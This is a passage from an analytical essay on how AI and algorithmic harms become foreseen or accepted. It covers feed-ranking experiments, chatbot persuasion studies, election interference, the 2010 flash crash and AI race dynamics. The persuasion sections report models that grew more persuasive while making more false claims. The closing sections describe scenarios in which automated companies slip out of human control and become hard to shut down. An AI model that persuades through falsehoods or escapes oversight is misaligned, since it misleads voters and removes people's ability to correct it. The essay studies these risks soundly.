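Stone replied that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed. The two sides agree that Meta ran the study and stopped it, but they disagree about why Meta stopped it and whether the result was sound. The underlying documents were not public when Reuters wrote, so outsiders could read only the passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen.

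Meta's objection to the method has some merit. People who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better. But a flawed study is usually a reason to run a better one. Meta did take part in a larger experiment with outside academics that same year, which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues published in 2025. Adults who left Facebook for the six weeks before the US election felt slightly better than those who left for only one week, by 0.06 of a standard deviation on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety. Meta's participation makes it harder to accuse the company of refusing to investigate at all, although a study of adults provides little evidence about teenage girls.

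If the lawyers are right about Meta's motive, the company stopped checking after the first sign of harm, before confirming it, and could then have said for years that it had no proof. Investigators should not let it benefit from that. If a maker stops checking because the results are getting worse, they should treat it as having learned what the check would probably have shown.

### Does blaming knowledge discourage research?

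Hagey and Horwitz could describe Facebook's mistakes in such detail because Facebook employed people to study its feed and write memos about it. xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. If the public and the courts punish the company that keeps better records, other companies will learn to keep fewer, and nobody will know what is wrong with their products, which will be no safer.

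A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its product is seriously harmful. A $5 million study would settle the question, and a fix would cost $300 million. Suppose also that any serious harm eventually becomes public and leads to a penalty. If the study finds harm, the company either pays for the fix or carries on and pays the penalty, whichever is cheaper.

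| Penalty if it knew | Penalty if it never looked | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $100 million | $30 million | $95 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $30 million | $35 million |
| $500 million | $500 million | $150 million | $95 million |

With the first set of penalties, a selfish company saves $65 million by not looking. Lower penalties for companies that knew about the harm, as in the second row, almost remove the reason to avoid research, but the company still won't pay for the study and wouldn't fix the product even if it did. Only the penalties in the third row make it worthwhile for the company to look for the harm and repair it.

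The third rule would be unfair to a small firm that had no reason to suspect harm, so it should apply only after a first sign of harm, and only if a reasonable study was within the firm's means. Even then, a company might run a weak study designed to find nothing. Mandatory reporting and data access for outside researchers would make that harder. A company that finds a harm and promptly fixes it should also pay less than one that does neither, because otherwise it would lose money by being honest.

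### Hindsight and scattered knowledge

Once a harm has happened, the early warnings look much clearer than they did at the time. The legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking people whether a city should have paid for precautions against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged the question beforehand thought the risk justified the precautions. More than half of those who read the same evidence but knew a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking them. Instructions meant to counteract this hindsight bias made no significant difference.

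In hindsight, Peretti's email reads like an accurate diagnosis. But BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and other publishers that depended on Facebook had lost more, so the people at Facebook who read such complaints may have seen his email as another publisher's request to get its readers back. A fair investigator would also read the complaints that turned out to be wrong and judge how much this one stood out. It would be better still to have people who don't know what happened next judge the complaints received up to a given date.

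The date is also uncertain when knowledge is scattered. Suppose four teams in a company each think there is a 5% chance that a product is seriously harmful. Each team then sees a different warning sign that is three times as likely if the product is harmful as if it is safe. One sign multiplies the odds by 3, which raises a team's estimate to about 14%. If the signs are independent, someone who saw all four would multiply the odds by 81 and estimate an 81% chance of serious harm, but it is possible that nobody saw all four.

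Something like this may have happened at X, where safety staff struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact with their concerns. Three senior people responsible for preventing widespread harm announced their departures in early December, just before the new editing button arrived. If a company has made it this hard to pass on a warning, it is responsible for the delay, and the harm should not count as accepted from a later date because of it.

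The shift from unexpected to accepted harm is often best described with two dates. The first is when the company's combined information was first enough to expect the harm. The second is the date by which someone with authority certainly knew about it and could act. For Facebook's feed, these might be autumn 2018 and April 2020. For Grok, they might be June 2025 and late December 2025, and nearly all of the images counted so far came after the second date.

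## How these harms reach democracy

When Facebook's ranking system rewarded angry comments, some political parties responded with angrier posts. Parties that gain from attacking each other have less reason to explain what they would do in office, which also affects people who never read the posts.

A democracy needs voters who know enough to judge their government, and enough agreement about facts for rival parties to argue about the same events. It also needs elections whose losers accept the result, news organisations that can investigate the powerful, and rulers voters can remove. AI used for ordinary commercial goals can damage each of these.

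| What a democracy needs | What a system is built to do | How damage could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Informed voters | Win people over in conversation | It makes more claims, and more of them are false |
| Shared facts | Keep people using a feed | Hostile posts hold attention, so each side stops believing the other |
| Trust in elections | Spread posts that get a strong response | Organised accounts fake that response, and people doubt the result |
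| Independent media | Answer questions on the spot | News sites lose readers and income |
| Power that voters can remove | Attract more users than any rival | A few owners gain influence that no election can take away |

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic papers and sorted the risks they described into 13 categories, including democracy, information and power. They recorded researchers' concerns without judging whether they were plausible. Evidence that these harms occur has to come from other sources, and it is much stronger for some rows of the table than for others.

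### How feeds select hostile posts

Social media companies usually rank posts by how likely each user is to react to them, a proxy objective for showing people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects political content in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking system and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The participants rated all of these tweets in random order.

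The ranking system chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents than those participants would have seen in date order. Both differences were 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a tweet from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 59th percentile. Among political tweets, the chosen ones were angrier by 0.75 standard deviations. Participants said the chosen tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. They also valued the chosen political tweets less than the ones in date order, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their tweets.

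Asking users what they want would solve only part of this problem. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's 20 or so tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. Hostility fell, but mainly because users had rejected tweets from the other side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents were about as common as before. Such a feed might be more pleasant to read and still leave the two sides with fewer facts in common.

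Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, looked for an effect that lasted a little longer than the feelings people report just after reading a tweet, which may be gone by the evening. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they read. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension moved about 85 flagged posts a day down the feed for one group and added about 11 a day for another. Each group had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

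After a week, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues calculated that Americans' feelings about the other party took about three years to change by that much. The effects are less certain than this comparison suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it couldn't show whether either effect lasted.

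The extension had no statistically significant effect on how often people liked or shared posts, or on how long they spent on X. But the experiment was too small to establish that X could make its users less hostile with almost no loss of engagement. People who saw fewer flagged posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That drop of about a sixth could be chance, but X relies on advertising and would want to be sure before it changed everyone's feed.

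### Why switching off an algorithm may show nothing

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In one of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues recruited more than 20,000 users of each platform and showed some of them posts in date order for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms than the rest, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Other experiments reduced posts from politically like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. Neither change affected attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

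For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the ranked feed or one in date order for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Three quarters of them had already been using the ranked feed. Among the rest, switching to the ranked feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, or from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the date-ordered feed. Switching the ranking off for people who were used to it had no measurable effect on their views.

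The difference seems to come from the accounts that people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their date-ordered feeds too. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched to the ranking had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their date-ordered feeds than people who had not. An experiment that only switches ranking off can miss this effect, because ranking has already influenced which accounts both groups follow.

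Experiments in which people leave Facebook fit this explanation, because participants also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving the site reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, though that result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

The Meta experiment also tested Facebook's ranking under unusual conditions. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed, partly to slow false claims about voter fraud, so the ranked feed contained less misinformation than it normally would. The date-ordered feed had fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and the effects of these differences could have cancelled out.

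Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between the parties, whichever way people switched feeds. This matches the result of the Meta experiment. Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect, probably because they changed only the most hostile posts. Switching between whole feeds also changes how much sport, news and celebrity gossip people see.

The result from X is uncertain because it depends on 1,206 people who had chosen a date-ordered feed, and they may react to ranking differently from other users. The harm to democracy would be that one company's ranking rule can move political opinion while users think they are just reading the news, whether the move is to the right or the left. The rightward shift in this result does not prove that Elon Musk, who owns X, arranged it, because earlier research found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years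 before he bought the company.

None of these experiments could measure how ranking changes what politicians and publishers write. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people gives a party no reason to rewrite its posts, so the Polish party that turned negative on Facebook would have posted the same way throughout such an experiment. The results, whether null or positive, therefore can't show whether ranking causes this kind of harm.

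Hostile feeds are best classed as a worse-than-expected harm. Where managers have seen this evidence and left the ranking unchanged, the harm has become an accepted one. It would be deliberate only if someone had tuned the ranking to favour one side. There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see, fairly good evidence that it can change what they think, and weak evidence that it has changed the politics of a whole country.

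### More persuasive and less accurate

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can answer an individual voter's doubts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for political positions with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

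Telling the models about the person they were talking to added only about 0.4 points to their persuasive effect, although many people expect AI to persuade by using personal data to target each voter's weaknesses. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked much better. With that instruction, they moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points when they were simply told to be as persuasive as they could.

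Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This procedure did not reward accuracy. The researchers then checked 466,769 claims from all the conversations, using a language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

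| Change to the model | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, possibly chance | +4.89 |
| Telling the model to make things up | −0.73, possibly chance | −2.51 |

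The two changes that clearly made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling the most persuasive models to use facts also reduced their accuracy. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The most persuasive combination of methods produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. A voter would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims in a conversation with the most persuasive chatbot, and about one in an average conversation.

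### Chatbots against debating champions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* compared models with each other, while *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare, and could win £1,000. In text conversations with members of the public, the models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

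The models' advantage seems to be speed. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as a person, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Under these limits, the models did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let debaters chat with the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

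People could not spot the false claims. The share of false claims they heard was almost uncorrelated with whether they thought their conversation partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims also made them feel they had learned a lot, just as true ones did. A voter can leave such a conversation more confident but worse informed, without noticing.

Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A campaign would therefore do best to use its chatbot in the last days before a vote, or to keep the conversation going. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

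A change in opinion does not always lead to action, but in another experiment it did. Compared with a control group, people who talked to a model gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. Both effects disappeared within five months.

This is strong evidence about what happens in one conversation, but much weaker evidence of harm to a society. Participants were paid to take part and typically talked for 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a political campaign for that long.

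### When lost accuracy becomes a foreseen side effect

Suppose a campaign hires a firm to build a persuasive chatbot, and the chatbot tells voters many falsehoods. If the firm expected honest persuasion and had no reason to doubt it, this is a worse-than-expected harm. That defence has been hard to believe since 2025, when *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reported in its abstract that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. A firm that learned the methods from that paper would have known about the loss of accuracy.

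Publishing evidence of a harm is enough to make it foreseeable. The harm is foreseen once someone who can change the product reads the evidence and believes it applies, or finds the same problem in the firm's own tests. A firm that copied a rival's methods might honestly not know about the problem. But if its staff had heard of it and decided not to check their own chatbot, they would be deliberately ignorant, as X may have been about Grok.

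The false claims are a side effect if the firm could have persuaded just as many people without them. The evidence suggests that it could. Telling a model to invent things did not make it more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that true and false claims were about equally linked to persuasion. Persuasion seems to depend on the number of claims, so deleting the false ones would probably lose the campaign some votes unless it replaced them with true ones.

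A firm can also reduce the harm by checking claims before voters see them or by training its model on better examples. In the 2025 experiments, such training raised accuracy without making the model less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a firm can also choose a more accurate model. A firm that knows all this and changes nothing has accepted the harm, and if it tells the model to lie, the harm is deliberate.

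A firm could fairly reply that human campaigners mislead people too, so the harm from its chatbot should be judged against what voters would have heard otherwise. If the chatbot replaces a dishonest leaflet, voters may even end up better informed. But the firm can only use this defence if it has measured how much both the chatbot and the sources it replaces mislead voters.

### Answers that replace visits to news sites

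Search engines used to answer questions about the news by sending readers to newspapers. Many now write the answers themselves. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary about 1% of the time.

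About 18% of the searches produced a summary. If the summaries caused the whole difference in clicks on ordinary results between searches with and without them, they reduced total clicks on those results by about 8%. If 60% of searches produced a summary, the loss would be about 28%. A local newspaper that earned 40% of its income from search visitors would then lose 11% of its income, equivalent to roughly one reporter in nine. The true effect could be smaller, because Google may show summaries mostly for searches where people would not have clicked on a result anyway. Pew's figures cover websites of every kind, and news sites may do better or worse than average.

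Social media feeds can have a similar effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations made up 27% of X's date-ordered feed and 11% of its ranked feed. People who switched to the ranked feed did not stop following news accounts, but they received less news.

This has not necessarily made voters more ignorant. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2026) found that people can learn about politics as well from a chatbot as from searching the internet. But a chatbot can describe last night's council meeting only if somebody attended it and wrote a report. If the newspaper that employed the reporter closes, the chatbot and the search engine both get worse, and local politicians have one fewer person watching them.

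When a company handles most of a country's searches, the visits that news sites lose to its AI answers are an accepted side effect, because the company can count them and profits from keeping users on its own pages. The wider decline of news is a diffuse harm, because several companies' chatbots and feeds contribute to it, as do readers' habits, and newspapers were losing money long before these systems existed. There is reasonably good evidence that news sites are losing clicks, but still little evidence that AI answers have weakened the press across a whole society or reduced what voters know.

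### Influence that voters cannot remove

Persuasive AI could concentrate political power in two ways, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. The richest campaigns, companies and governments might be able to afford the best models. Even if everyone had the same access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models can be used to promote. For example, if two candidates rented the same chatbot and it produced slightly more persuasive arguments for lower taxes than for higher ones, the candidate who wanted to raise taxes would be at a disadvantage despite having equal access.

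This argument is about what could happen, and their experiments did not test it. The 2025 experiments provide some evidence against the first route. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it choose the replies predicted to persuade most. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A charity, a village campaign or a foreign intelligence service could use the same method, so cheap persuasion may spread power more widely without making elections more honest.

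What happened on X makes the second route look more worrying. Users could switch off the ranked feed, but by then doing so made no measurable difference to their views. Voters cannot remove a platform's owner as they can a president after four years, and leaving the platform does not change what everyone else sees.

Economic power is easier to measure. In 2025 Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of the country's spending on cloud computing, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. AI developers rent much of their computing power from companies like these. This concentration began before the current AI boom, but AI gives customers another reason to depend on the same few suppliers. A government whose tax office depends on a cloud supplier it cannot replace will find it harder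 to regulate that supplier.

AI may also weaken voters more gradually, as institutions need fewer people to work for them. That harm is diffuse. Most economic concentration is also diffuse, because it results from many separate purchases that each make sense. Concentration becomes an accepted side effect when a company knows its customers cannot leave and makes no effort to change that. An owner who adjusts a model to favour his own party does deliberate harm. National economic concentration is well documented, but there is little direct evidence that AI has yet made any democratic government harder to remove.

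### Elections from 2024 to 2026

The clearest cases in recent elections are deliberate. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had ordered it. Biden won the primary, and nothing suggests the call changed the result.

Deceptive election deepfakes were less common in 2024 than many people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI-generated content in elections around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. Most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI. This count does not measure how many votes changed, but it makes it hard to blame deepfakes for that year's results.

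In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Intelligence documents described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that suddenly became active in his support two weeks before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days before the second round, and Romanians voted again in May 2025.

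Whoever organised those accounts acted deliberately. They took advantage of TikTok's software, which was built to spread whatever seemed popular. For TikTok, the harm may have been either worse than expected or an accepted side effect, depending on what its staff knew before the vote. The damage certainly affected the whole society, since a court annulled a national election. It is much less certain how many votes the recommendations won. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned afterwards that courts should not annul elections on the strength of classified intelligence alone. Some of the lost trust came from the annulment itself, because Georgescu's supporters believed the court had stolen his victory.

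Experiments during real campaigns show that chatbots can affect how people feel about candidates. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models talk to more than 2,000 Americans before the 2024 election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Researchers arranged these conversations, so the experiments do not show that AI changed the election results in any of the three countries.

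By 2026, some campaigns and covert influence operations had reportedly used AI to exchange text messages with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite several such reports, including a case study by the company Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports make it more plausible that the effects seen in experiments will reach real voters.

All of these experiments took place before the US midterms of November 2026, so they cannot show whether AI changed any of the results. Counting deepfakes or text messages would not show this either, because a message can reach millions of people without persuading any of them. Because individual votes are secret, the best test would be for a campaign to randomly choose which neighbourhoods its chatbot contacts, then compare the official vote counts there with those in the other neighbourhoods.

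An effect too small to notice nationally could still decide a close election. If a chatbot talked to 10,000 voters in one congressional district and persuaded 200 of them, or one in 50, to switch sides, the margin would change by 400 votes. In 2024 a House seat in California changed hands by 187 votes.

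## Harm that no single party produced

Diffuse harms (Type 1), which many parties' systems produce together, are hard to judge by what the makers expected. In the version of the chatbot example with forty unconnected makers, each could predict correctly that its bot alone would never bring down a bank. Ordinary testing would have missed the combined effect, because a maker who tests only its own product covers none of the 780 possible pairs among the forty systems.

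In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", one of Critch and Russell's stories, a free program uses public data to make predictions about people. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested within a year. Some of those people can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, and each arrest makes the person look riskier to the next employer. An employer that knew everything about its own hiring could still miss this cycle. The scientists who wrote the program are easy to identify, but they didn't reject or arrest anyone.

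### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and regained much of the loss the same day (CNN, 2010). The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

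At 2:32 p.m., with prices already volatile and buyers scarce, a fund management firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The firm's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That rule works if high volume means plenty of buyers. But many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, and they soon began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. The selling program was therefore reacting to high volume that reflected little real demand. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the worst 15 seconds or so, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the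 total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Total volume was therefore about 55,000 contracts, and 9% of that, the share set by the rule, is roughly 5,000.

Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The E-mini's price steadied when trading resumed, but some individual shares kept falling. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

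The market could collapse without any firm's software malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it, and found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Together with slower intermediaries, these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

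People still disagree about the trigger. The report did not name the seller, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas investment firm. The firm said it was hedging risk for its investors and perhaps 250 others were also trading. The data company Nanex argued that the firm never placed orders that would execute immediately, but a later academic study found that half its orders were of that kind.

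In 2015 the CFTC alleged that software used by another trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from London, had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for over two hours before the crash. According to Gulf Times, his orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders at the time, and he changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The orders were bluffs meant to make other traders expect a fall. Sarao later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day, and a court ordered him to pay over $38 million (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). But an analysis in farmdoc daily, published by the University of Illinois, found that on most days his tactics moved the price by about the smallest possible step, and cast doubt on whether he could have set off such a collapse.

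Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010). That still seems right after Sarao's admission, because his bluffs and the large sale would both have mattered less in a calm market. A diffuse harm can therefore include a crime. Sarao meant to deceive other traders, and a court could punish him for that, but there is no sign that he was trying to crash the stock market.

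### The Production Web

The flash crash was over in less than an hour. Critch and Russell's "Production Web" story is about a similar failure that lasts for years and has no automatic pause.

The scenario begins with several competing companies selling software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Nobody has a good reason to object at this stage, because goods get cheaper, quality of life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.

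Competition makes it hard for anyone to keep people in charge. Automated companies negotiate faster and prefer to trade with others that are equally fast. Firms that insist on human workers can't match their prices and eventually automate or close. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes managers giving up authority under the same pressure, because keeping it would put them at an immediate disadvantage.

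At some point people begin to worry, but they can't agree on when to stop or how much to slow down. Auditors find no records that a person can follow, and even the directors of these companies can't tell whether their companies still serve anyone. By now the companies also provide basic necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. Backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed shutdowns would make switching the system off easier.

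In the last stage, mines, builders, power companies, hauliers and robot factories supply one another with everything they need. These businesses no longer depend on people as workers or customers, so they lose nothing by harming them. They use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. Humanity may manage to shut them down, which would cause decades of hardship, or it may not survive.

The last stage is the most speculative. A company in the web would still have human shareholders, at least on paper, and governments could seize a mine long before the oxygen ran out. Critch and Russell answer that industries can become hard to control well before that point, as with the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to regulate.

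### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave a more general version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They assume that AI improves steadily, with no sudden jump and no machine uprising. The argument has six premises:

1. Governments, economies and cultures currently produce results that suit people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy.
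3. As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some institutions already reward harmful behaviour, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other. For example, a company can use its wealth to change the law, and then use the law to get richer.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

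The third premise has attracted the most criticism. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that some people will still own capital, that AI can invest it for them, and that governments can tax whatever AI earns. It adds that people with money also decide what culture and products sell. Kulveit replied that property and taxes depend on the state, which is one of the systems in question. He noted that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since one was beheaded in the process.

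Another question in the notes is how the few dozen people who run leading governments and AI companies could lose control if their AI does what they want and warns them truthfully. They would have every reason to cooperate, and there would be few of them to persuade. Extreme concentration of power therefore seems more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept losing control after a century in exchange for wealth and power until then, and that once some did, others would have to follow to keep up.

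Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, political movements and open conflict. He expects the fear of advanced AI to disrupt society, perhaps before the technology does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions whether people need to control AI systems directly to keep control of what they care about.

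These objections make the sixth premise much less certain, though a world in which most people have lost their influence would still be terrible. They also affect who is accountable. If a small elite keeps its power while everyone else loses theirs, identifiable people can see what is happening and could stop it, so the harm would look much more like an accepted side effect than a diffuse one.

### When both companies can see what is coming

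Companies can also produce a shared harm that all of them foresee. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to release a powerful model early or wait for more safety tests. The numbers show how good each result is for each company, including the effects of any accident.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A releases early** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

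If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both release early and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Critch and Russell's decision tree handles this case poorly because, once a harm is classified as Type 1, the tree has no question about what the companies expected. A race whose dangers every participant understands therefore gets the same label as a crash that surprised everyone. An investigator should also ask what each party expected the combined result to be.

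The two companies may do better if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each waits until the other releases early, then releases early in every later round, and suppose a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as one now. If both always wait, each gets 3/(1 − δ). A company that releases early gets 4 now and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good if δ is ½ or more, so companies that care enough about the future can cooperate without a regulator. This is the hope in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It depends on each company being able to see what the other does and on there being a next round. A company that expects its next model to give it an unbeatable lead has little reason to worry about retaliation.

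A common rule can work even in a single round. If a regulator reliably imposes a penalty worth more than 1 point for early release, each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

### "If we stop, others will continue"

AI companies that warn about the dangers of their own work often defend it by arguing that rivals would carry on without them, so stopping would do no good. That conclusion can be false even if rivals would carry on.

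Suppose a company's work will harm 100,000 people, and that if it stopped, rivals would take over enough of the work to do a fraction r of that harm. Stopping would spare 100,000 × (1 − r) people. At r = 0.9 it would spare 10,000, which is still a large number. The defence that rivals would do the harm anyway fully succeeds only if r is at least 1. It can be more than 1 if the rivals are more reckless, as companies that pride themselves on safety tend to believe. But r can also be negative, if the company's own releases made its rivals hurry. Nobody can measure r in advance, and the company estimating it has a large financial interest in a high figure.

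The defence seems wrong even when r is 1. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead of stealing a whole bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have hurt nobody, yet the villagers go hungry. If the defence excused each bandit, it would excuse them all, and a large enough group could cause any harm without anyone being responsible. The bandits are responsible for taking part in a raid whose total effect they understand.

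Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards depends on the same reasoning. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense for a single company in the position of A or B. But if every company adopted the same condition, only one that was far ahead would ever have to pause, and in a close race none would.

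In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

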